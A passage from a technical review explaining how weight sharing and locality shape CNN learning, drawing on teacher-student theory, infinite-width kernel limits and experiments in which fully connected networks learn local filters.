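Lahoti's bounds describe how the number of examples grows, but not what happens during training. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, solved a model in which the whole course of training can be compared exactly. Each input has $P$ positions with $D$ numbers at each, like the many channels at each position in a deep layer of a CNN. A fixed CNN with one filter, the teacher, produces the labels:

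$$y=\sum_{p=1}^{P}g(\lambda_p)+\sigma\xi.$$

Here $\lambda_p$ is the response of the teacher's filter at position $p$, $g$ is a smooth activation function and $\sigma\xi$ is random noise in the label. Two student networks learn to reproduce the teacher's output. The CNN student uses the same filter at all $P$ positions, while the LCN student has a separate filter at each. Both train by SGD and use each example once.

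When $D$ is very large, the error depends only on how much the students' filters overlap with the teacher's and with one another. Mori and Weber derived differential equations for these overlaps, and simulations with $D=1{,}000$ already closely matched the equations' solutions.

Suppose the inputs at different positions are uncorrelated and both students use the same learning rate. If the starting overlaps also match, as they nearly do for random filters when $D$ is large, then after $t$ examples the errors satisfy

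$$\varepsilon_{\text{LCN}}(Pt)=\varepsilon_{\text{CNN}}(t).$$

The LCN goes through exactly the same stages as the CNN but needs $P$ times as many examples. With four positions ($P = 4$), the LCN's error after 40,000 examples equals the CNN's error after 10,000.

The reason is in the gradients. For a filter that reads one position at a time, and leaving out a common scale, one example changes the weights by

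$$\Delta w=\eta\,\delta\sum_{p=1}^{P}g'(\hat\lambda_p)\,x_p\quad\text{(CNN)},\qquad \Delta w_p=\eta\,\delta\,g'(\hat\lambda_p)\,x_p\quad\text{(LCN)},$$

where $\delta$ is the label minus the student's output and $\hat\lambda_p$ is the student's response at position $p$. On average, the shared filter therefore moves $P$ times as fast.

That alone does not make the match exact, because SGD also has a random component, which matters more at high learning rates. But when positions are uncorrelated, the vectors $x_p$ are nearly at right angles, so the squared length of a sum of $P$ contributions is about $P$ times that of one. One CNN step therefore has the same average effect as $P$ steps of an LCN filter and adds the same amount of randomness. The match holds at any learning rate and with any amount of label noise. In simulations, it also held with ReLU activations.

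In this model, the structure added by weight sharing makes learning more effective but does not replace it. With sharing, each example is worth $P$ examples to the filter, but both students still have to learn all of the filter's values, and they pass through the same intermediate stages.

### The cost of a filter that is too large

Mori and Weber also studied locality by giving the CNN student a larger filter than the teacher's. If the teacher's filter covers one position and the student's covers three, the student can store the teacher's pattern in the first, second or third part of its filter. All three are correct because the outputs are added over all positions.

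This freedom slows learning down. A random filter starts with almost the same small overlap with each solution, and the forces towards the first and the third nearly balance. The error stays on a plateau until a small random difference between the two sides has grown large enough to decide between them. This difference starts at about $1/\sqrt D$ and grows like $e^{\kappa\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the number of examples divided by $D$ and $\kappa$ is a constant. It becomes large when

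$$\alpha\approx\frac{\ln D}{2\kappa}.$$

The student with the larger filter therefore needs on the order of $D\log D$ examples, while one whose filter matches the teacher's needs on the order of $D$. If $D$ rises from a million to a trillion, the plateau's length, measured in units of $D$ examples, roughly doubles. Mori and Weber found this by solving their equations numerically, not by a general proof. The plateau also appeared when positions were correlated.

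The logarithmic penalty and the factor of $k$ that an FCN incurs for its lack of locality in Lahoti's problem measure different things, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Mori and Weber keep the number of positions fixed as $D$ grows, so their constants include any dependence on that number. Their student with the larger filter also still shares its weights.

### Correlated positions and noisy labels

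Different parts of a photograph tend to resemble one another, so their contributions to a shared filter partly repeat the same information. Mori and Weber represent this by a correlation $c$ between the corresponding numbers at any two positions. The factor of $P$ is then no longer exact. In an example with $c=0.5$, no label noise and equal, fairly high learning rates, the LCN converged faster than the CNN.

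Noisy labels add another difficulty. With a constant learning rate, they keep disturbing the weights even when the student has nearly reproduced the teacher, so some error always remains. For small learning rates $\eta$, the final errors are approximately

$$\varepsilon_{\text{LCN}}=\frac{P\,\eta\sigma^2}{\pi\sqrt{1+2T}},\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{CNN}}=\varepsilon_{\text{LCN}}+\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c\,P(P-1)}{\sqrt{(1+T)^2-c^2T^2}},$$

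where $T$ is the mean square of the teacher's weights. Take $P=6$, $T=1$ and $c=0.5$. In units of $\eta\sigma^2/\pi$, the LCN's error is $6/\sqrt3=3.46$ and the CNN's extra term is $15/\sqrt{3.75}=7.75$. The CNN's total is 11.21, about 3.2 times the LCN's. With $c=0$ the extra term vanishes and the errors are equal.

The cause is that a shared filter produces similar errors at every position. At equal learning rates, the error in the response at any single position has the same variance in both students. In the LCN, errors at different positions come from different filters and are uncorrelated, so they partly cancel when the network sums its outputs. In the CNN, they come from one filter applied to correlated inputs, so they have correlation $c$ and cancel less. With $c=0.5$, the sum of six such errors has $6+30\times0.5=21$ times the variance of one error, compared with 6 times for uncorrelated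 errors. The nonlinear activation function reduces the resulting ratio from 3.5 to 3.2.

Equal learning rates are not the fairest comparison, however, because the final error is proportional to the learning rate and the CNN can learn well with a lower one. Mori and Weber gave each student the constant rate that minimised its error after a chosen number of examples. The LCN then did better in short training runs and the CNN in long ones. When positions were correlated, the CNN's best rate was always lower than the LCN's. The CNN still approaches the teacher faster than the LCN at low rates, so it can use a lower rate to reduce the lasting effect of noise and still get close to the teacher before training ends.

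The LCN's early advantage comes partly from its starting weights. Before training, the CNN applies one random filter to correlated inputs, so its outputs tend to be wrong in the same direction. The LCN's random filters are unrelated, so their outputs partly cancel. For $P=6$, $T=1$ and $c=0.5$, the formulas give a starting error of 13.65 for the CNN and 8.83 for the LCN.

Mori and Weber also derived an approximate formula for the number of training examples at which the CNN overtakes the LCN. With four positions, filters that cover one position, $T=1$, $\sigma=1$ and $c=0.5$, it gives about $2.1D$ examples, or 2,100 if each position has $D=1{,}000$ numbers. The derivation assumes weak correlations and very short training, but the formula matched the numerical results surprisingly well. In this model, correlation and label noise delay the benefit of weight sharing but do not remove it, provided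 that each network has a suitable learning rate.

### Shifted copies of the training examples

Data augmentation can provide the same information without weight sharing, by keeping the filters separate but also training the network on shifted copies of each example. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (Waber, Piccolo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in a related model. The teacher applies an unknown pattern at $r$ different shifts and adds up the results. The pattern is as long as the whole input of $N$ numbers, so the problem has no locality.

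One student shares a single filter across the same $r$ shifts. A second has independent filters that each read the whole input. A third has the same architecture as the second, but at each step it averages the gradient over all $r$ shifted copies of the example.

Waber and colleagues counted how many examples it takes for at least one filter to reach a fixed correlation, such as 0.5, with the pattern or a shifted copy of it. A purely quadratic activation usually cannot identify the individual shifts, so in that case they measured how much of the filter lies in the space that the shifted patterns span. A random filter starts with a correlation of about $1/\sqrt N$. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

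| Activation function | Weight sharing | Augmentation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely quadratic | $N$ | $N$ | $rN$ |
| Information exponent $p\ge3$ | $N^{p-1}$ | $N^{p-1}$ | $rN^{p-1}$ |

Weight sharing and augmentation with every shift each reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of $r$. The information exponent $p$ describes how hard the pattern is to detect at first. When a filter's correlation with the pattern is $m$, the average force towards the pattern is proportional to $m^{p-1}$, which is tiny at the start if $p$ is large. With $N=10{,}000$ and $r=10$, the quadratic problem ($p=2$) takes about 10,000 examples with sharing and 100,000 without. For $p=4$, the figures are $10^{12}$ and $10^{13}$. The type of activation function can therefore affect the number of examples needed far more than weight sharing does.

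Augmentation does not change the average gradient in this model. A shifted input is as likely as the original and has the same label, so the average over all possible examples already includes every shift. But the gradient from a single example is mostly noise, and averaging over its shifted copies removes part of that noise. Training can then use steps $r$ times as large without the noise overwhelming the average gradient. In simulations that followed one filter, its correlation with the pattern grew identically under sharing and augmentation.

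Augmentation, however, requires more computation than weight sharing, because the network must process $r$ copies of every example. It also needs more filters, because each one aligns with a single shift, usually the one it was closest to at the start. For the filters to cover all $r$ shifts with high probability, the theorem requires slightly more than $r\ln r$ of them, which is about 23 for $r=10$. With weight sharing, one filter represents all the shifts once it has learned the pattern.

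The equality also depends on using every shift. In the residual networks of Pogodin and colleagues, training on 16 shifted copies of each CIFAR-10 image recovered only a little over half of the accuracy lost by removing weight sharing, though those networks were also much deeper than the ones in the theorem. The lower bound for the network with neither aid applies to one version of SGD with prescribed step sizes, so a different training method might need fewer examples.

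### From Gaussian inputs to photographs

In the models of Mori and Weber and of Waber and colleagues, the inputs are normally distributed numbers without edges, textures or objects. Mori and Weber assume the same correlation between all positions, whereas in photographs the correlation weakens with distance. Their equations allow for this weakening, but they have not yet worked out its effect. Lahoti's inputs do contain a localised pattern, but it has the same form every time and always fits within one patch. A real cat varies in size and posture, and it can lie across the boundary between patches.

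The teachers in both 2026 models are also convolutional, so the correct answer is computed the same way at every position and a shared filter is never the wrong choice. For photographs with a regular layout, like the landscapes in Elsayed and colleagues' example, using different filters for different regions can work better. Neither model includes this benefit for the LCN, although its errors are smaller when positions are correlated.

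The students in both models also never see the same example twice, so they cannot memorise their training data. This simplification probably favours the LCN, because image classifiers usually train on the same photographs many times, and an LCN has more weights with which to fit accidental details. A saving of a factor of $P$ in new examples therefore doesn't translate directly into a difference in accuracy on a fixed dataset such as CIFAR-10.

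All the CNNs and LCNs in these theorems have a single layer of filters. In a deep network, the upper layers learn from features that the lower layers are still learning, so slow learning in the lower layers could delay learning in the upper ones. This might partly explain why removing weight sharing reduced accuracy far more in a residual network on ImageNet than in shallower networks on CIFAR-10, but single-layer models can't be used to test this.

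## Very wide networks, where sharing can lose its effect

Image classifiers usually have hundreds of channels per layer. Theorists often let the number of channels grow without limit, because this makes random networks simple to describe. In this limit, a CNN can make exactly the same predictions as the LCN with the same connections, in which case weight sharing has no effect.

### From random weights to a kernel

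As in the theory of the deep image prior, a random network with very many channels is a Gaussian process, which means its values are jointly normal, but here each value belongs to a whole image rather than a position in one image. The covariance function, or kernel, $K(x,x')$ measures how similarly random networks tend to respond to two images $x$ and $x'$. If the average response is zero, the kernel describes the process completely.

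To see how a CNN becomes a Gaussian process, take a one-dimensional image and let $y_{j,\alpha}(x)$ be the response of channel $j$ at position $\alpha$. Before its activation function, the next layer computes

$$z_{i,\alpha}(x)=\sum_{j}\sum_{\beta} w_{ij,\beta}\,y_{j,\alpha+\beta}(x).$$

The weights are independent normal numbers with mean zero, so for fixed $y$ the sums are normal too. Their covariance depends on the layer below only through

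$$K_{\alpha,\alpha'}(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}y_{j,\alpha}(x)\,y_{j,\alpha'}(x').$$

This is an average over $n$ channels, so it converges to a fixed value as $n$ grows. Each layer then turns one fixed table of similarities into another, in a way that doesn't depend on the individual weights. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) proved this for deep CNNs with and without pooling in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*.

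If the labels are coded as numbers $t$, the prediction for a new image is

$$f(x)=k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}t,$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between training images and $k(x)$ those between $x$ and each training image. This is the average output of all the random networks that fit the training labels exactly. It is therefore what guess-and-check would give on average if anyone could run it on an infinitely wide network.

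### Why pooling decides whether sharing matters

Leaving out constants, the covariance between two positions in the next layer of a CNN is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_\alpha(x)\,z_{\alpha'}(x')\big]\propto\sum_\beta K_{\alpha+\beta,\,\alpha'+\beta}(x,x').$$

Only equal offsets $\beta$ appear, because different weights in a filter are independent. If $\alpha=\alpha'$, the right-hand side involves only matching positions in the layer below, and the same holds all the way down to the input. An LCN has the same covariance as the CNN when $\alpha=\alpha'$, since both images pass through the same filters at each position. The two networks differ only when $\alpha\neq\alpha'$, where the LCN's covariance is zero because its filters at different positions are independent, while the CNN's is generally nonzero.

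Without pooling, the readout has a separate random weight for every channel and position. Products of weights for different positions average to zero, so only same-position terms reach the output. Average pooling gives all positions the same readout weight, which keeps every pair. With $d$ positions,

$$K_{\text{no pooling}}=\frac1d\sum_{\alpha}K_{\alpha,\alpha},\qquad K_{\text{pooling}}=\frac1{d^2}\sum_{\alpha,\alpha'}K_{\alpha,\alpha'}.$$

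Without pooling, the kernel contains only terms that are the same for the CNN and the LCN, so the two networks make the same predictions when given the same training set.

Suppose each image has two positions, each containing a patch $A$ or $B$, and the kernel between two patches is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. (This happens, with suitable scaling, if the patches are orthogonal and equally long and the activation function satisfies $\phi(-a)=-\phi(a)$.) The only training image is $x=(A,B)$, with label 1, and the test image is its shifted copy $x'=(B,A)$. The prediction for $x'$ is $K(x,x')/K(x,x)$.

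| Network | $K(x,x)$ | $K(x,x')$ | Prediction for $x'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, no pooling | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LCN, no pooling | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CNN, pooling | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| LCN, pooling | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Only the CNN with pooling recognises the shifted image. Pooling merely halves the LCN's kernel, which leaves its predictions unchanged. (With ReLU, an LCN with pooling keeps some cross-position terms, but they reflect only the strength of the patches, not whether they match.)

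The equality also requires the weights within a filter to be independent. If they are correlated, products of weights at different offsets no longer average to zero, and from the second convolutional layer on, even same-position terms depend on whether the weights are shared. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) reports such correlations in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Weights close together in a filter were correlated in every layer, and more strongly in later layers.

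### Finite networks trained by SGD

Novak and colleagues compared the infinite networks with finite ones trained on CIFAR-10. All the trained networks in this table classified every training image correctly.

| Network | Trained, finite | Infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 54.48% | 58.94% |
| CNN, no pooling, small learning rate | 66.69% | 67.14% |
| CNN, no pooling, ReLU and large learning rate | 75.24% | 67.14% |
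| CNN, pooling | 85.15% | 77.43% |

Removing weight sharing from the infinitely wide CNN with pooling leaves essentially the kernel of a CNN without pooling, so accuracy would fall from 77.43% to about 67%, based on the infinite column.

Weight sharing has no effect in an infinitely wide network without pooling, yet a finite CNN trained with a large learning rate beats the infinite network by 8 points. Fully connected and locally connected networks (LCNs) did not gain from training this way. Novak and colleagues therefore attribute the CNN's gain to equivariance, which only weight sharing provides.

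Their direct comparison of a CNN with an LCN isolates the effect of sharing less well, because the CNN had 1,024 channels and the LCN 32. In a smaller test with equal numbers of channels, both networks approached the accuracy of the infinite network as they became wider, so any benefit from sharing faded. That test used only 500 training images, shrunk to 8×8 pixels, and a smooth S-shaped activation function. On full-size CIFAR-10 images, sharing did help Neyshabur's deep networks, which also lacked pooling.

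### When gradient descent trains every layer

The Gaussian process also describes a very wide network in which only the readout is trained. Sharing might therefore lose its effect simply because the filters never change. The neural tangent kernel covers the case in which gradient descent changes every weight:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_{\theta}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta},$$

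where the sum runs over all the parameters. One small step on the squared loss changes the prediction for $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\Theta(x,x_i).$$

In a very wide network with the usual scaling, each weight moves so little that $\Theta$ keeps its starting value during training. The trained network then makes the same predictions as regression with a fixed kernel. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved this for fully connected networks of large but finite width and gave an efficient method for computing the exact kernel for convolutional networks.

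Without pooling, sharing has no effect on this kernel either. The gradient of a shared weight adds up contributions from every position, but each includes its position's readout weight, which has a random sign. The products of contributions from different positions therefore cancel in $\Theta$ over many channels. In Mori and Weber's model, where sharing speeds up learning $P$-fold, they do not cancel because the model adds the responses at all positions with equal weight, as pooling does.

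Arora and colleagues compared the kernels with trained CNNs of 1,024 channels on CIFAR-10, without batch normalisation or data augmentation:

| Layers | Trained, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Trained, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

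The best kernel is about 6 points less accurate than the best trained network. Without pooling, the kernels are more accurate than the trained networks at 3 and 6 layers. Adding more layers raises the trained network's accuracy by a total of more than 15 points but barely improves the kernel's, so the deep networks must be learning something that the fixed kernel lacks.

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, tested which training practices were responsible. Their eight-layer CNN without pooling reached 60.73% accuracy with a small learning rate, below its tangent kernel's 66.8%. A larger learning rate, weight decay and early stopping together raised the CNN's accuracy to 77.47%. With the same three changes, a fully connected network reached 55.44%, still below its kernel's 58.3%. Training every layer does not help by itself, since the Gaussian-process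 kernels, which correspond to training only the last layer, usually did slightly better than the tangent kernels.

They also shifted the test images. The accuracy of a wide CNN without pooling fell as fast as that of a fully connected network, so equivariance seemed to give it no advantage. A narrower CNN trained with weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly. Lee and colleagues conjecture that a network can benefit from equivariance only when its training is far from the kernel limit. The experiments did not include LCNs, so they cannot separate the effect of sharing from that of locality.

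With data augmentation, the CNN did almost as well without pooling as with it. Using random crops and flips as well as the three training aids, it reached 85.63% without pooling and 86.68% with pooling, while the fully connected network reached 69.35%. Lee and colleagues suggest that equivariant hidden layers help a network learn invariance from augmented examples.

### How learned features restore the effect

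Part of the benefit of weight sharing seems to appear only when training changes the features. Aitchison (2019) points out in *Why bigger is not always better* that an infinite Bayesian network has a fixed kernel and so cannot learn representations. In a finite network, the kernel can change during training.

If training gives a channel similar readout weights at two positions, the cross-position products no longer cancel, so a CNN without pooling gains some of the terms that pooling would have provided. An LCN doesn't gain these terms, because the channel's filters at the two positions are unrelated unless training also makes them similar.

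*Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (2023) derived a related effect for Bayesian networks with one hidden layer whose width grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Learning in a fully connected network only multiplies the whole kernel by one number, whereas learning in a CNN can adjust many local parts of the kernel separately. LCNs lack this form of feature learning, so it depends on weight sharing as well as locality.

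Great width does not by itself prevent feature learning. Consider a network with $H$ hidden units whose output is their weighted sum divided by $\sqrt H$. If each unit's contribution changes by about $1/\sqrt H$ in a useful direction, the output changes by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt H}\times H\times\frac{1}{\sqrt H}=1.$$

As $H$ grows, the network can therefore fit its data while each unit hardly changes. If the designers divide the output by $H$ instead, each contribution must change by about 1 to have the same effect, so the features must change too. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) distinguishes the kernel and feature-learning limits by this choice of scaling. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) uses the feature-learning limit, in which the kernels change during training even at infinite width. The result that sharing loses its effect therefore applies to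 the kernel limit, not to every very wide network.

### Locality and the rate at which error falls

Locality keeps its advantage in the kernel limit. In *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021) studied how quickly the error of kernel regression falls with the number of training examples $n$. In the main case, the target applies an unknown random function to every patch of the input and adds up the results. One student model uses the kernel of a CNN with pooling, and the other uses the kernel of an LCN, which is the same as the kernel of a CNN without pooling.

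Kernel regression learns a function as a sum of waves, smooth ones first, and $n$ examples are enough for roughly $n$ waves. For a filter that reads $s$ numbers, the number of waves with frequency up to $\kappa$ grows like $\kappa^s$, so the student learns frequencies up to about $n^{1/s}$. The energy of the target above frequency $\kappa$ is proportional to $\kappa^{-a}$, where $a$ is larger for smoother targets. The remaining error is therefore

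$$\varepsilon_{\text{CNN}}\propto n^{-a/s}.$$

The size of the whole input does not appear. The LCN has to learn each wave separately for each of $p$ patches, which gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{LCN}}\propto\left(\frac np\right)^{-a/s}.$$

Suppose $a=1$ and the input has nine numbers, with a patch starting at each. Halving the error takes 8 times as many examples with filters of size 3, and 512 times as many with filters as large as the input. Removing sharing multiplies the number of examples needed by 9 at every error level, so the factors of 8 and 512 stay the same.

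The derivation relies on heuristic methods from physics. Favero and colleagues did prove, for a regularised version of the problem and under an extra assumption, that the rate does not depend on the input size. Simulations matched the predictions even with only 100 to 1,000 examples. The error of local kernels also fell faster on CIFAR-10 when their filters were smaller.

Favero and colleagues conclude that a CNN's performance comes mainly from locality rather than weight sharing. This is true of the rate at which error falls as the number of training examples $n$ grows, but on a fixed training set a constant factor can matter just as much. With 1,024 patches and an error proportional to $n^{-1/3}$, removing sharing would multiply the error by about 10.

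The rate depends on the size of the student's filter, even if the target uses smaller patches, because a fixed kernel cannot learn to ignore the unneeded part of its filter. In Mori and Weber's model, where the filter is learned, an oversized filter added only a logarithmic factor to the number of examples needed. If the student's filter is smaller than the target's patches, the error stops falling before it reaches zero.

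A deep CNN can keep the advantage of small filters even though its upper units depend on the whole image. Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2022), in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, showed that its kernel adapts to the scale of the target. In a network with filter sizes 3, 2 and 2, for example, units in successive layers depend on 3, 6 and 12 inputs. The network's kernel learns functions of 3 neighbouring inputs most easily and functions of all 12 least easily. If the target depends only on a small neighbourhood, the size of that neighbourhood controls how fast the error falls, whereas the rate for a fully connected kernel depends on the size of the whole input.

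These networks have no pooling, so their kernels would be the same without weight sharing, and the advantage comes from locality and depth alone. To justify leaving out pooling and overlapping patches, Cagnetta and colleagues removed both from a LeNet, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 62% to 53%. They call this "reasonably close", but the nine-point drop is larger than the gain from weight sharing in Neyshabur's networks.

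They also trained the kernel on targets produced by another deep CNN with random weights. Although the target had the same hierarchical structure as the student, the error fell at the slow rate set by the full input size. Random deep CNNs produce functions too varied for a fixed kernel to learn efficiently from high-dimensional inputs. When a network does learn its features, the separate contributions of locality and sharing are less clear. In October 2026, Mori and Weber still described separating their effects as largely an open problem.

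## Whether training can find the convolutional structure by itself

A fully connected network can represent any CNN exactly, so training could in principle produce locality and weight sharing without designers building them in. In experiments on small and medium-sized datasets, ordinary training from random weights has usually produced neither. With some help, networks have learned locality almost completely but weight sharing only roughly.

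### Releasing a CNN from its constraints

In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (2019), d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues removed a CNN's constraints partway through training to find out when it needs them. They saved the CNN's weights at several points in training and converted each copy to an FCN. In the earlier example with eight inputs and eight units, this means writing the three shared weights into 22 entries of an 8×8 matrix and setting the other 42 to zero. The FCN at first computes the same function as the saved CNN, but further training can change every entry separately.

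The CNN had three convolutional layers with pooling and reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 150 epochs. A fully connected network of the same size as the converted networks, but with ordinary random starting weights, reached between 55% and 57.5%. A network converted before any training, so it started with random filters in a convolutional arrangement, reached 62.5%. One converted after about 20 epochs was more accurate than the finished CNN, and those converted near the end matched it.

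The constraint therefore matters most early in training. The CNN leads the 57.5% baseline by 14.5 points. The convolutional starting point alone provides about a third of that lead, and keeping the constraint for the first 20 epochs or so provides the rest. Some of the converted networks' gain over the CNN may come from the learning rate, which was 0.1 for the CNN and 0.01 after conversion. But d'Ascoli and colleagues also found converted networks that beat their CNN in experiments with Adam and in experiments with AlexNet on CIFAR-100.

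The converted networks stayed close to a convolution even though no constraint required it. To measure this, d'Ascoli and colleagues divided the norm of the weights outside the original patches by the norm of all the weights. This ratio never exceeded 8% in the converted networks, compared with about 97% in the ordinary FCN. At 8%, the weights outside the patches account for less than 1% of the sum of squared weights. The filters inside the patches also hardly changed, so they remained nearly equal across positions.

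The few weights that grew outside the patches formed silhouettes of objects from the training images. They did not help on their own but improved accuracy when combined with the local filters. An FCN thus has good solutions near the convolutional ones, but SGD from ordinary random weights does not reach them. All the networks kept the CNN's pooling, which may have handicapped the ordinary FCN by combining unrelated units.

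### Deleting weights until local filters remain

Neyshabur kept the ordinary random start and changed the training method. His algorithm, β-LASSO, is a variant of LASSO, a statistical method that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each step has two parts:

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\big(\nabla L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)\big),$$

$$\theta\leftarrow\begin{cases}\theta' & \text{if } |\theta'|\ge\beta\lambda,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

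The first part is a gradient step that also moves every weight towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, whatever the weight's size. The second part deletes any weight smaller than $\beta\lambda$. With $\eta=0.1$, $\lambda=10^{-5}$ and $\beta=50$, all among the values Neyshabur used, the penalty moves a weight by 0.000001 per step, while the deletion threshold is 0.0005. A deleted weight can return only if a single step carries it past the threshold, which requires a gradient of at least 0.005. As the learning rate falls during training, the required gradient rises, and deletions become almost permanent.

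The justification comes from Neyshabur's bound, which is lower for networks with a short description. For a network with $n$ possible weights, of which $s$ are nonzero and take $k$ different values, describing the pattern of connections takes at most

$$s\log_2(kn)+2\log_2 n$$

bits. The full size of the network enters only through the logarithm. With 256 million possible weights, it adds about 28 bits for each weight that remains. Neyshabur also observed that the architectures that needed the fewest parameters to fit the training data were the most accurate when they were all made very large.

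With 50,000 examples and 16-bit weights, the bound falls below 100% error only if fewer than about 1,800 weights remain. β-LASSO kept more than 36,000 in the first layer alone, so the bound guarantees nothing about its error. The bound is a reason to search for networks with few weights, but it doesn't explain the accuracy β-LASSO reached.

| Training of the shallow FCN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
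|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 78.63% | 51.43% | 91.80% |
| Penalty without deletion ($\beta=0$) | 82.45% | 55.58% | 93.80% |
| β-LASSO ($\beta=50$) | 85.19% | 59.56% | 94.07% |

On CIFAR-10, β-LASSO closed about nine tenths of the gap between the fully connected network (FCN) and the equivalent locally connected network (LCN), which scored 85.86%. When the FCN was trained with SGD, its first-layer filters covered the whole image, though neighbouring weights had similar values. When it was trained with β-LASSO, each filter covered only a small region and used only some of the pixels there, probably because adjacent pixels carry much the same information.

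Neyshabur's algorithm has no information about which pixels are neighbours, so the locality must come from the data. But the data included altered copies of the photographs, and making those copies requires some knowledge of images.

β-LASSO recovers locality but not weight sharing. Its penalty falls when a weight becomes smaller, but there is no reward for making two nonzero weights equal. Neyshabur left sharing for later work because his bound rewards it only when the ties follow a simple pattern. The omission cost little in this test, since removing sharing from the shallow CNN had lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 1.2 points.

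In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) obtained local filters by deleting weights in a different way. They trained a fully connected network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs reduced to 32×32 pixels. After each training run, they deleted the smallest 30% of the remaining weights in each hidden layer, reset the others to their values from early in the first run, and trained again. After thirteen rounds, about 1% of the weights remained, and accuracy on the 1,000 classes had risen from under 9% to over 12%.

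The units with the most remaining connections had local filters for edges and colour contrasts, much like those of a CNN. Similar filters appeared at different places, although the training data included no shifted copies of the images. When Pellegrini and Biroli repeated the procedure with fewer images, down to 2% of the original number, both the locality and the gain in accuracy disappeared. A network therefore needs a lot of data to learn even the locality of convolution in this way.

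### Sharp edges and local filters

Plain SGD can also produce local filters if the data have the right statistics. Ingrosso and Goldt showed this in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022), using artificial 28×28 images. They drew smooth random patterns from a normal distribution, with the same statistics at every position, and passed each pixel through a function that turned gradual transitions into sharp edges. The two classes of images differed in how far correlations between pixels extended.

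An FCN with 100 hidden units classified more than 98% of the images correctly. About half of its units developed filters confined to a small region, while the others developed wave patterns across the whole image. To measure how local a filter $w$ is, Ingrosso and Goldt used

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2},$$

which equals $1/n$ for a filter with $n$ equal weights and zeros elsewhere. It is 0.1 for a filter that reads ten pixels, and about 0.001 for one that reads all 784.

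They then trained the same network on normally distributed images that had exactly the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no local filters appeared. Translation invariance and correlations between neighbouring pixels are therefore not enough to produce local filters.

A simplified model with one unit shows why. Leaving out the average over the two classes, its weights change according to

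$$\frac{dw}{dt}=a\,Cw+c\,\Delta T(w,w,w).$$

The matrix $C$ contains the correlations between pairs of pixels, and $\Delta T$ describes how groups of four pixels vary together beyond what the pairs predict. The coefficient $a$ changes during training. For normally distributed images, $\Delta T=0$, so only $C$ affects the filter. When the image statistics are the same at every position, multiplying by $C$ strengthens or weakens waves that extend across the image. The unit's filter ends up made of a few such waves, so it covers the whole image. Sharp edges make $\Delta T$ nonzero, and its strongest components are local. In the full network, local filters appeared only later in training, after the network had learned from the pairwise correlations.

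The local filters together covered the image and looked much like the filters of a CNN trained on the same task. Ingrosso and Goldt count this as learned weight sharing, although each unit had to learn its own copy. Their main experiments fixed all the output weights at the same value, which combines the units much as average pooling does. Local filters still appeared when they trained both layers.

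Photographs have sharp edges too, yet ordinary training on them does not usually make an FCN convolutional. One reason may be the amount of data. In one test on 20×20-pixel images, Ingrosso and Goldt used 40 million training examples, 800 times as many as CIFAR-10 has. Photographs also have different statistics in different parts of the frame, and their classes depend on much more than the size of a random pattern.

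### Separate filters that grow alike

Ott and colleagues tested whether networks with built-in locality would learn weight sharing. They trained LCNs on MNIST digits and measured the Euclidean distance between filters at different positions in a layer. When the digits were centred, the filters grew further apart during training. When the digits were shifted, the filters grew closer together, and larger shifts brought them closer still. Rotating the digits did not have this effect, and adding noise had it only at the highest noise levels.

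Shifts help because they expose every position to similar features, but they lead only to approximate weight sharing. Channel 5 at one position need not detect the same pattern as channel 5 at another, since later layers can learn to use them differently. Euclidean distance also depends on the size of the weights, so part of the reduction could come from smaller filters instead of more similar ones.

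Training on shifted images made LCNs much less sensitive to position. On CIFAR-10 test images shifted by up to a quarter of their width and height, the best LCN reached 68.4% accuracy, compared with 43.3% for an LCN trained without shifts. The best CNN reached 74.3%. Even if the LCN's filters had become identical by the end of training, it would have missed some of the benefit of weight sharing, which in Mori and Weber's model speeds up learning from the start.

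### Learning where to start

Useful structure can also be in the starting weights. Bencomo and colleagues, whose meta-learned starts almost removed the CNN's lead on coloured shapes, used a method called Meta-SGD. For each task, the network takes one step,

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\odot\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Meta-training adjusts both $\theta$ and $\alpha$ so that the loss on new examples from the same task is low after this step, on average over many tasks. The researchers meta-trained 430 models across four architectures and three kinds of task, trying 16 sizes of each architecture and keeping the best. For comparison, they trained the same architectures from random weights for up to 200 steps.

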